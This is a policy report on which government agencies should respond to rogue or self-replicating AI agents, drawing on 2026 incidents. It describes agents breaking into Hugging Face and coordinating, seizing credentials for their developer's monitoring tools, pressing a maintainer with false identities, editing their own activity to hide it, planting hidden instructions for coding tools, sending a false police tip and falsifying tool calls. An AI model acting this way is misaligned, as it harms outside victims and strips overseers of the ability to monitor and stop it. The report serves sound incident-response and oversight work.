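# Cybersecurity agencies and responsibility for rogue or self-replicating AI agents

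## Rogue AI agents and the agencies that handle malware

National cybersecurity agencies, such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in the United States and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in the United Kingdom, coordinate the response when malicious software spreads or intruders break into computers. During 2026, several AI developers disclosed that their own AI agents had entered outside systems without being instructed to. The best-known case was an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI developers could still switch off their agents, but it is much less clear who in government would act if an agent were running on machines that its developer could not reach.

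*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a RAND Corporation study, found that governments lacked a common framework for analysing and responding to such incidents, and a clear threshold for starting an emergency response. Cybersecurity agencies are the natural candidates to fill the gap, because they already deal with programs that spread from computer to computer without permission.

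### Agents, copies and three different cases

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software tools, such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, so that it can carry out many-step tasks with little human intervention. A fairly ordinary program passes text to the model and carries out the actions it chooses. The model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough hardware can run it. Switching off the computers that run the model stops the agent, but a copy of the weights stored elsewhere can still be run.

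An AI agent is rogue if it goes outside the limits set for it and takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take. The term does not imply malice. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. An agent working on a cybersecurity exercise tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent was pursuing the goal it had been given, but nobody had approved its method.

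Autonomous replication means that an agent obtains computing resources and runs further copies of itself without human help. Loss of control is much more serious. It means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible. Somani and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any case in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. If an agent strays for an afternoon until its developer stops it, the agent is rogue, but this isn't loss of control in the stricter sense, which would call for a national emergency.

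Three cases need different responses, and public discussion often runs them together.

The first is misuse, where a person directs the agent to do harm. This includes prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in a web page or document that the agent will read, without interacting with the agent directly. Practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 treat the resulting actions as instructed, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Misuse involves a human adversary with a motive, whom the police can look for.

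In the second case, a rogue agent is still running on its developer's machines. The US agencies' term here is "SI control incident", which roughly means that an agent's significant uninstructed actions have compromised its operator's limits or oversight. (SI stands for "super intelligence". ExecutiveGov reports that a recent executive order tells executive agencies to use this term in place of "artificial intelligence". It does not imply any level of ability.) The developer has the logs and can end the run. If an agent installs the program surrounding its model on someone else's computer but still calls the model over the internet, the developer can stop it by refusing the calls.

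The third case is a self-hosted copy, a copy of the model running on computers the developer does not control. Such a copy can exist without autonomous replication, because some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and a thief could steal unpublished weights. Most people who run published models do so for harmless purposes. A self-hosted copy becomes troubling when it behaves as a rogue agent and nobody is both able and willing to stop it. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the October practices call for developers to pay particular attention to any channel through which an agent could copy weights or run a model unmonitored.

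Official guidance does not yet divide the field along these lines. The US standards institute NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes one option as a two-part structure, with the first part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and the second on "misuse, malfunction, or other unintended actions". The second part would cover both a criminal's use of an agent and an agent's own departure from its task. This grouping may be sensible for an engineer repairing the damage, but it is less useful for deciding which agency should lead, because only misuse involves a culprit who can be arrested and only a self-hosted copy is beyond the developer's power to shut down.

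The organisation under attack will often be unable to tell which case it faces, because it sees only a stolen password in use or a strange program on a server. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga, who has a commercial interest in the subject, counted roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four developers disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims he lists was training or testing an agent when it was hit. Such a victim would probably ask for help in the same place as any other victim of a break-in.

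### What CISA and the NCSC do on an ordinary day

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, describes itself as the operational lead for federal cybersecurity and the national coordinator for the security of critical infrastructure, such as power and water. Much of its daily work is sharing information. It warns of attacks under way and runs Automated Indicator Sharing, a system through which government and companies exchange indicators of compromise. These are traces, such as a file fingerprint or a network address, that others can use to recognise the same intruder. If all goes well, one hospital can find an indicator in the morning and another can use it to block the same malware by the afternoon.

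Vulnerability coordination deals with flaws that intruders may not have exploited yet. Someone who finds a flaw in a widely used product reports it privately, the coordinator brings in the manufacturer, and the warning goes out to users together with a repair where possible, because intruders can exploit a published flaw that has no repair. CISA's *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024) sets out standard procedures for civilian federal departments to follow in both kinds of work, from identifying an incident to recovering from it and tracking whether the fixes succeeded.

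CISA also leads on "asset response", the official term for helping the owners of affected systems limit the damage and recover, as opposed to pursuing whoever caused it. Private companies' cooperation with the agency is largely voluntary. An agency fact sheet, CISA (2023), refers to enabling partners to make "informed and voluntary risk management decisions".

The NCSC does comparable work for Britain. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports of cyber attacks, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant, according to ITPro's *AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had*. Its Early Warning service told 8,500 organisations that they might already have intruders. The service matches reports of suspicious activity to the organisations enrolled in it, and it matched more than 50 million events in twelve months, according to techUK's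 *NCSC Annual Review*. So both agencies already do for malware much of what an early response to a spreading AI agent would require.

However, these agencies have mainly dealt with human opponents. The NCSC managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May 2026, and its chief executive said around 75% were believed to have links to states, as reported in RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. Analysts can study a foreign intelligence service's aims and past operations, but they have no such history to study for an agent that broke into a system while trying to finish a test.

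On 4 August 2026 the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, responded to AI agents' "unsanctioned actions" on the open internet by calling for strong safeguards, real-time oversight and plans for the unexpected, the UK Defence Journal reported. His advice was for the people who build and run agents. He did not announce that the NCSC would take charge of an agent that escaped its operators' control.

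### The other agencies involved

Three other kinds of body have a stake in the matter, and each country has its own version.

| Ordinary task | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence, warnings and help to victims | CISA | NCSC |
| Criminal investigation | Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) | National Crime Agency and other police |
| Signals intelligence | National Security Agency (NSA) | GCHQ |
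| Testing of advanced AI models | CAISSI, a centre within NIST | AI Security Institute (AISI) |

Police want evidence and a suspect, so investigators want an affected machine left as it is, which can conflict with the victim's wish to wipe it and get it running again. In the United States, CISA leads the federal civilian response and coordinates with the FBI on investigation and with the Office of the Director of National Intelligence on intelligence, according to PolicyRisk, an unofficial reference site. In Britain, either the NCSC or law enforcement may lead on incidents in the fourth category of the government's severity scale, according to Briefly's *NCSC demands action amid 50% surge in major UK cyberattacks*.

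Signals intelligence agencies collect foreign communications and protect their own governments' secrets. They are less separate from cyber defence in Britain, where the NCSC is part of GCHQ, than in the United States, where CISA is part of a civilian department. The NSA has nonetheless moved into this field, and its Super Intelligence Security Center helped write the October practices.

CAISSI and AISI are the bodies with direct experience of how advanced models behave under test. ExecutiveGov reports that CAISSI drew on its own secure testing of such models when it helped develop the practices. Neither body is an emergency service, so the people who best understand a misbehaving agent work in different organisations from those who take companies' reports of break-ins.

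### The Morris worm and the first response team

Until 1988, no institution was responsible for handling malware either. On the evening of 2 November that year, a program written by Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, began spreading across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. It was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without any user's help. It destroyed no files, but it used so much computing power that many of the main US research centres could hardly work.

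GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an audit by Congress's investigators, describes a poorly prepared response to the worm. Users who spotted it did not know whom to tell, and there was no emergency plan. Staff at many sites disconnected their computers, which worked in the short run but cut them off from news of the repairs. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory received conflicting fixes and had no specialist on site to tell them which to trust. A warning sent from Harvard took 26 hours to reach the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, three miles away, according to Communications of the ACM.

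Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm, and within about a day Berkeley had posted repairs for both software flaws it exploited. By Friday evening, two days after the outbreak, most sites were clean. Accounts differ on how much the government contributed. According to Communications of the ACM, William Scherlis and Stephen Squires, two scientists at the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, led the response. The papers collected with the Department of Defense's *Summary Report of the Executive After Action Assessment Team* (1988) credit an "old boy network" of computer scientists and state that government personnel did not eradicate the worm. Scherlis's own description, that he and Squires checked other people's fixes, passed them on and answered queries, partly reconciles the two accounts. This work provided the coordination that had been missing.

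DARPA set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT) at Carnegie Mellon University in mid-November 1988. The Pentagon's review team wanted a national centre, staffed around the clock, to receive reports, coordinate solutions and verify the source of fixes, because a fake fix would be an effective way to spread another worm. Announcing the new team in December, DARPA (1988) argued that no single organisation could keep all the necessary expertise in house. CERT therefore began as a coordination office of five people, with more than 100 outside specialists on call.

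Other teams followed, and in 1990 they formed an international forum to share information. In 2003 CERT became the model for a US government team, whose functions CISA later took over. Britain's NCSC opened in 2016. Scherlis came to see the growing number of teams as a success, reasoning that nobody would have trusted a single central team enough to tell it about their own failures.

GAO had doubted whether existing law covered worms, since no federal statute mentioned them, but a court later convicted Morris under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. Responsibility is still split, with response teams handling the program and police and prosecutors handling its author. When an AI agent goes rogue, police and prosecutors have no obvious person to pursue, because nobody instructed the agent to act as it did.

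### Four tests of ownership

An agency can help with a risk without owning it. Ownership requires four things, and the events of 1988 illustrate each of them.

One is a duty to watch, which means somebody must have the job of looking for the problem and receiving reports of it, whether or not anyone volunteers them. Nobody officially counted the machines infected by the Morris worm, partly because, as GAO observed, no organisation was responsible for doing so. The familiar figure of 6,000 came from estimating that the worm had infected a tenth of MIT's machines and extrapolating to the whole network. A Harvard researcher who asked around put the number at 1,000 to 3,000. Reports of control incidents have a similar weakness today. The October practices include a reminder of any legal obligation developers have to report cyber incidents to CISA, but sharing details specific to control incidents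 with CAISSI and the NSA is voluntary, as The Vanguard USA reports.

An agency responsible for rogue AI agents also needs the authority to make someone disconnect a machine, preserve a log or install a repair, or a dependable route to a body that has that authority. CERT could only recommend such steps. Recommendations were often enough among researchers who mostly knew one another, although some sites had reportedly still not reconnected almost a month after the worm. They would be less effective against a self-hosted copy of an agent on the servers of a hosting company that did not answer its email.

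The agency also needs staff and tools suited to the problem. Somani and colleagues warn that firewalls and malware detection are essential but may not be enough to contain an AI system, particularly one that has gained significant control over resources before anyone notices. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*, participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop said that an agent can reach many connected services, so isolating one computer may not stop it. A large cybersecurity workforce therefore only partly meets this requirement if none of its members can examine a model.

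The last test is accountability for failure. In 1988 users, network operators and software vendors were all unsure who was responsible for protecting the networks, so no one in particular could be held accountable. Several bodies can usefully share the work, as they do with malware, but a minister or legislature must be able to name in advance the official who would have to explain why an agent went unnoticed or why nobody stopped it.

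## The 2026 incidents and who responded to them

In 2026 four AI developers and one government testing body disclosed that their agents had acted on outside systems or people without authority. Nearly all the known cases began while someone was training a model or testing how well it could hack. Most of the information about the incidents comes from the organisations that ran the agents, and some published much more than others. The Hugging Face incident is by far the best documented, because the victim and the developer both gave accounts and outside researchers read many of the agents' logs.

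### Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The agents should have had no access to the public internet, but some had it by 8 July. Most of the agents involved used an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market.

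According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets, gained administrator-level access to a connected cluster of machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected keys to Hugging Face's cloud accounts, internal network and messaging system. They went from a single server to high-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

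The known damage was small by comparison. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar test. The company found no tampering with the public models it hosts. One of its employees told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the agents altered a private code repository and proposed a change to the software in it. The change never went into use, but an intruder with the same access and worse aims could have done much more harm.

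Two researchers from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the logs. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, though news reports often described a single agent.

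Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to separate serious alerts from routine ones, and a combination of alerts revealed the intrusion. Staff closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced stolen credentials. On 13 July they locked out the agents that were still active. They also contacted the cloud company Modal because the agents had taken over a customer's application there and were using it as a base.

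By then most of the agents had stopped. A large group, including the main coordinators of the attack, went silent at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, which slowed the attack more than anything else did. Wijk and colleagues think an external process probably killed these agents, but they could not establish what it was, and nobody has publicly explained it.

Hugging Face reported the break-in to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. It could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible, but not which model the system used. Staff had tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models, but safety filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They instead used GLM-5.2, a model with published weights that they could run on their own machines. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the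 intruders had reached its data.

OpenAI discovered its own involvement while investigating something else. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged agents, running on a different internal model, that were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems. About five and a half hours later, staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs. Early the next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service, and they called the company, nine days after the agents first broke in. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

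OpenAI had earlier chances to step in. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were probing the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal server. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

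The shutdown was gradual too. OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the family of internal models. They stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July. On 29 July they found another version from the same family still running with little traffic, and shut it down.

### The other disclosures

Anthropic's case involved no escape, but on 30 July the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). According to the Mitiga executive writing in TechRadar, a misunderstanding with the firm running the tests had left the machines connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described an offline simulation. The effects spread beyond the three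 organisations when one model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers download Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, including one at a security company.

AISI deliberately gave the models internet access in its tests, and it switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure what the models could do at full strength. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that in 122 runs with seven models, AISI found 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread over 10 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

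In the most serious incident, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under another identity. Other agents sent malicious files to real people, planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools, and left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. AISI's general network monitoring picked up unusual traffic and the institute declared a security incident, but it had no system designed to monitor the tests as they ran. The project's maintainer had to spot and reject the malicious code. AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

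Far less information is available about the remaining cases. According to TechRadar, OpenAI agents reached the Medicare portal of Services Australia, the agency that delivers Australia's public health insurance and welfare payments, and OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after the breach. Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, and Google took about four months to confirm it. Scientific American reported that Meta disclosed a similthe test error that gave one of its models internet access, and the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Anthropic has said that one of its models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Nobody detected it until late September, 72 days later.

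These delays measure different things. Anthropic's 72 days ran until somebody noticed, Google's four months ran until the company was sure, and OpenAI's 84 days ran until the victim's government heard. The delay in notification matters most to a victim, who needs logs to find out what an intruder did. The TechRadar article gives 90 days as a typical period for keeping logs. On that schedule, an Australian investigator would have had less than a week to save the earliest entries, and a company that first heard from Google after four months would probably have had none left from the time of the breach.

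In the table below, a dash marks a point that TechRadar and Scientific American leave open. It does not mean that nothing happened.

| Case | What the agents reached | Who noticed | How long it took | Who was told | Who stopped it | Part played by a cybersecurity agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (OpenAI agents) | 41 servers, four private code repositories, five customer datasets | Hugging Face | Nine days from break-in until OpenAI knew | Law enforcement, Modal, the public | Hugging Face on its own systems; OpenAI a week later at the source | None documented |
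| Tests from April (Anthropic) | Three organisations; 15 systems installed a malicious package | – | At least three months from the earliest case to disclosure | The public, on 30 July | – | – |
| AISI tests | An open-source project and real people | AISI's network monitoring | – | The public, in August | The maintainer refused the code; AISI declared an incident | NCSC comment and general advice |
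| Medicare portal (OpenAI agents) | A Services Australia portal | – | 84 days to notification | The Australian government | – | – |
| Meta test | One company | – | – | The public, in August | – | – |
| Google, May | Three companies | – | About four months to confirmation | – | – | – |

### What the agencies did

The FBI is the only national agency named in connection with the Hugging Face response, and its role is unclear. *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report published in The Straits Times and based partly on unnamed sources, says Hugging Face called the FBI before OpenAI admitted its involvement. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether it had opened an investigation. OpenAI said the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them. OpenAI's own report a month later gave much the same sequence of events, but added a customer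 enquiry on 17 July that Reuters' sources had not mentioned.

No action by CISA is documented. Hugging Face's disclosure refers to outside forensic specialists and law enforcement. OpenAI's chapter on the response names lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, METR, Redwood Research, Hugging Face and JFrog, whose software the agents had exploited. Neither account mentions CISA, although it may have received a report or offered advice privately.

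MeriTalk reported that another federal official, Pete Waterman, publicly warned vendors to stay out of the federal market if they cannot react as fast as an AI attacker. Waterman directs FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US government use. His warning sets a condition for suppliers, and it would not have given Hugging Face anyone to call on the weekend of the attack.

Hugging Face expelled the agents by itself, so the most plausible way an agency could have helped was by connecting the company with OpenAI sooner. Hugging Face's evidence included the address of an OpenAI server, and Wijk and colleagues found that Hugging Face had rejected some of the agents' attempts to open accounts because the traffic came from OpenAI. OpenAI had known since 5 July that agents had taken over one of its internal servers. An agency with both pieces of information might have made the link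 before 20 July. But OpenAI would have had to report a problem that then looked purely internal, and there is no public evidence of when Hugging Face recognised the address.

As far as public accounts show, Britain's NCSC only gave advice. Its chief technology officer said in an August statement that "relying on detection alone after the fact of an incident will not be enough", according to UKTN's *NCSC concerned over ‘unsanctioned actions’ of frontier AI models*. The centre later issued interim guidance that organisations using agents should restrict each agent's access, log its activity so that they can trace actions to a particular system or user, and keep an emergency way to shut it down, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Formal guidance was still in preparation. UKTN and Scientific American describe no operational role for the NCSC in the AISI case, where one part of the British government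 had been running the agents.

The record is weakest for Australia. A cybersecurity agency had the clearest reason to act in the Medicare breach, because the victim was a government service. TechRadar does not identify the department that received OpenAI's notice or the one that took up the case, so it is unclear whether the Australian Signals Directorate, which is responsible for the government's cyber defence, played any part.

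### Whose machines the agents ran on

Whoever controlled the computers running the model could have switched off the agents in the Hugging Face incident at any time. The agents had placed small control programs on Hugging Face's servers and were running commands through the application at Modal, but the model choosing those commands remained at OpenAI. The detailed chronology in OpenAI's report includes the theft of source code, credentials and datasets but no copying of model weights, so nobody had to search the internet for a self-hosted copy.

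Responsibility for stopping the agents was split between Hugging Face and OpenAI. Hugging Face could evict them from its systems but could not switch them off, and OpenAI, which could, did not know that it needed to. Some agents therefore kept running after the eviction. Wijk and colleagues describe one that got an error message when its access failed, took it for a fault caused by heavy traffic, and decided to wait until the service recovered.

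Agents also weakened OpenAI's control over its own machines. On 19 July they obtained administrator rights over a cluster in the company's cloud and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials belonging to its security monitoring tool. Responders had to remove 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The agents did not prevent the shutdown, and OpenAI does not describe any attempt to do so. But a developer's ability to stop an agent depends on its control of the systems it would use to do so, and agents had taken over some of those systems.

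AISI's tests fit the same pattern, since the agents never escaped the institute's test environments. The conclusion is partly inferred for Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Medicare portal. According to TechRadar, the roughly 30 disclosed accounts involved models in training or evaluation, so the models were presumably running on computers controlled by a developer or testing firm. The article does not report who ended each run, or whether anyone stopped it before it finished.

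Stopping a model does not remove what it has left on other systems. The malicious package in Anthropic's incident could keep running on the machines that had installed it, and the accounts from AISI's tests remained available for another agent to use. Ordinary incident response can deal with leftovers like these because they are files, accounts and passwords. But someone has to tell the owners of the affected systems where to look, and in most of these cases only the developer had the logs to do it.

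### How far to trust the record

Nearly everything known about these cases comes from the organisations that had most to lose from them. The independent review of the Hugging Face attack by Wijk and colleagues is a partial exception. OpenAI chose the period they could examine, which ended on 13 July, and could remove non-public information from what they published. They stated that they knew of no important omission beyond those marked in the text. But the review did not cover the break-in at OpenAI itself or any of the company's response, so the account of who shut down what comes from OpenAI and the advisers it hired.

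Another weakness was that the reviewers, who had some 1,300 very long transcripts to get through, delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They found errors in the model's work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also found that the agents in about 7% of the transcripts had falsified tool calls, although every example they saw was a small and obvious experiment.

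The number of incidents is also uncertain. Developers have disclosed roughly 30 accounts, but the Mitiga executive estimates that the true number is probably more than 80, without explaining how he arrived at that figure. The known order of events has also changed as more companies have disclosed incidents. In July, MeriTalk called the Hugging Face breach the first known cyberattack by autonomous AI, but Google and Anthropic have since disclosed break-ins from May and April.

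Most of these agents were in tests that asked them to hack, often with safety filters turned off. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that talk of AI "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions behind such incidents. Ciaran Martin, the first head of the NCSC, attributed the common failure to a lack of monitoring. Neither point helps much in estimating how often agents stray in ordinary business use, where no developer studies the results and companies have little reason to publish near misses.

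Cases that nobody detected are missing, and they are not a random sample. A developer can find its own agents' misconduct by reviewing its logs, sometimes months later, and several of these incidents seem to have come to light that way. But it would have no logs from a self-hosted copy that someone else was running, so the absence of such copies from the developers' disclosures is only weak evidence that none has caused trouble.

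## What cybersecurity law covers and what the agencies can order

CISA and the NCSC played almost no visible part in the incidents of 2026. They could legally have helped, since the victim of a break-in can ask either agency for advice, whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But the law determines which events a company has to report, and whether officials can do more than advise after receiving a report. Legislators wrote most of these rules with human intruders in mind.

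### Two definitions of an incident

Section 3552 of title 44 of the US Code gives the basic American definition of a cyber incident. An event qualifies if it actually or imminently jeopardises, without lawful authority, the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or the information in it. Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered or destroyed the data. An event also qualifies if it violates, or imminently threatens to violate, the law or policies on security and acceptable use.

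On 16 October 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published a definition of an "SI control incident". It is an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for setting the scope of the task or ensuring human oversight. These measures can be implicit, so an operator does not need to have written down that its agent must not email strangers. The agencies also define a "near-miss" as an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

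National Law Review explains that the agencies deliberately contrasted their new definition of a control incident, where the AI system is the source, with the older definition of a cyber incident, where a system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when a rogue agent breaks into another company's systems. Other control incidents don't involve computer security at all. One of the agencies' examples is an agent that moves physical machinery without authorisation.

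The statute's rule-breaking branch can apply without an attack, so the contrast between target and source is slightly too neat. If an agent working for a federal department broke the department's security policy, that could already be a cyber incident, even if no system was harmed. However, section 3552 belongs to the law on the federal government's own information security and places no duty on a private AI developer.

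### What "uninstructed" leaves out

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor any "adversarial source" directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions that result from prompt injection and those of a backdoored model, which someone has secretly altered to misbehave in response to a particular trigger.

The distinction matters because the right response depends on what caused the action. If an attacker planted the instruction, defenders can find it, block it and warn other people whose agents may read the same page. If the agent arrived at the action by itself, other agents running the same model on similar tasks may do the same, so it makes sense to pause them all.

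But the people who respond first will rarely know which of the two they are facing. In July, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind the break-in or what anyone had told it to do. The instructions and the agent's reasoning were in OpenAI's logs. Even a developer with complete logs may need days to rule out a hidden instruction in the thousands of files and web pages that an agent has read.

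The qualifier is therefore more useful in a final report than on the first day of a response. A victim can start by treating the event as a break-in, because it urgently needs to close flaws and replace passwords in either case. The developer's decision is harder, because it must choose whether to pause similar agents before it knows the cause. Pausing them loses some time and computing power, but waiting could allow a second attack, so it is safer to assume the agent acted uninstructed until investigators find evidence otherwise in the logs.

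The definition is also difficult to apply when agents instruct one another. In AISI's tests, agents planted hidden instructions for AI coding tools. If a coding tool had followed them, that would have been a successful prompt injection, and the tool's actions would seem to count as instructed even though no human gave the instruction. Investigators would probably treat the first agent's behaviour as the control incident and the coding tool's actions as a consequence of it. That approach works for two agents, but it would be much harder to apply to the roughly 700 that joined the attack on Hugging Face and exchanged messages throughout.

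### Four examples

The table applies both definitions to four things an agent might do without instructions and outside its limits. No agency has ruled on these examples, and the answers are inferences from the definitions.

| What the agent does | Cyber incident under section 3552? | Control incident? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks into another company's servers | Yes, at the company it breaks into | Yes, for the agent's operator |
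| Makes an unapproved payment from an account it has permission to use | Not under the harm branch; perhaps as a breach of policy | Yes, if the payment is significant |
| Sends a false report to the police | Probably not | Yes, if significant, as an unauthorised outside communication |
| Copies its weights to another server inside its own company | Perhaps, as a breach of security policy | Yes, if it gets round a significant limit; a near-miss if a control blocks it |

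The break-in is the easiest to classify because its victim and source are obvious. In the payment example, the bank's computers work as they should and the agent uses a password it is supposed to have. If it had stolen the password, the payment would also be a cyber incident. The agencies list unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, so they clearly did not want the classification to depend on whether the agent had hacked anything.

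A false report to the police is further from ordinary cybersecurity. A public tip form accepts anything anyone types, so an agent can use one without damaging the system behind it. An Anthropic model did something like this when it sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. The police mainly needed someone to tell them the tip was false, and CISA's usual services, such as sharing indicators and repairing flaws, would have helped very little.

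Weights copied within a company could end up on a machine that nobody monitors, where an agent might run them unobserved. The October practices single out this risk. This example is the closest to autonomous replication, but a cybersecurity agency has a weak legal claim to be told about it, because no outsider sees the weights and nothing stops working.

### Where the reports go

Only federal civilian agencies in the United States currently have to report cyber incidents to CISA, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. CISA encourages everyone else to report voluntarily. The October practices include a reminder to developers to meet any legal obligation to report to CISA, but that obligation is mostly not yet in force.

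That duty comes from the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA). It will require covered companies to report a substantial cyber incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. Congress left the details to CISA, which published a proposed rule in April 2024 but missed a statutory deadline in October 2025 and its own target of September 2026. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), CISA sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and it was still under review on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) estimates that the rule will probably take effect in early 2027.

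CISA estimated that its proposed version of the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. One of these sectors is information technology, so the rule would probably cover large AI developers, although its final wording is not yet public.

Even so, the act fits rogue agents poorly. Its definition of an incident is narrower than the one in section 3552. The event must be substantial and must actually jeopardise information or a system, so a policy breach or a near miss isn't enough. Of the four examples in the table, only the break-in would clearly qualify, and the victim would report it, because under the act reports come from the organisation that experienced the incident.

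If the rule had been in force in July and had covered Hugging Face, CISA would have received a report of the attack from the company within days. OpenAI would not have had to report an attack on Hugging Face's servers. It might have had to report that agents had taken over one of its own servers, which it discovered on 5 July, but its lawyers could have argued that the event was not substantial. They could also have questioned whether an agent that the company itself was running had acted "without lawful authority". CISA might therefore have received evidence only from Hugging Face, and would still have needed OpenAI's evidence to connect the two events.

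The voluntary reports on control incidents and near-misses go to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center rather than to CISA. These reports should focus on what the agent did without approval and why, not only on which systems it compromised. Sending them there is sensible because CAISSI's staff are better able to interpret an agent's reasoning than the people who take ransomware reports. But it divides the evidence between CISA and two other organisations, and the developer's account may arrive long after the victim's.

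CISA's reporting form is also designed for attacks by people. The version it introduced on 9 November has questions about whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking or an insider, and it uses MITRE ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary of attack techniques, to describe the intruder's actions. A victim could describe a rogue agent's break-in well in these terms, since the agent would use many of the same techniques as a human hacker, but the terms would do little to explain why it broke in.

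Congress may add another reporting duty. The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill that would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours. This duty would depend on who a developer's customers are, although an agent can do the same damage whether or not its developer sells to the military.

### The October practices and their critic

The new definition appears in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which sets out ten voluntary practices covering preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. The document is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with limited supervision, particularly before release and with some safeguards switched off. Most of the incidents disclosed in 2026 happened under roughly these conditions.

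The agencies advise developers to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in the controls around them. An agent should have only the access it needs, and its network traffic should go through a monitored gateway that allows only a short list of destinations. Senior managers should accept the remaining risk before a training run or test begins. If something goes wrong, the developer should stop the agents involved, pause similar ones and preserve the model's weights and logs for investigators. It should also check the main facts with human reviewers and with models from a different family. The outside reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, had used a model that took part in the attack to do most of their reading.

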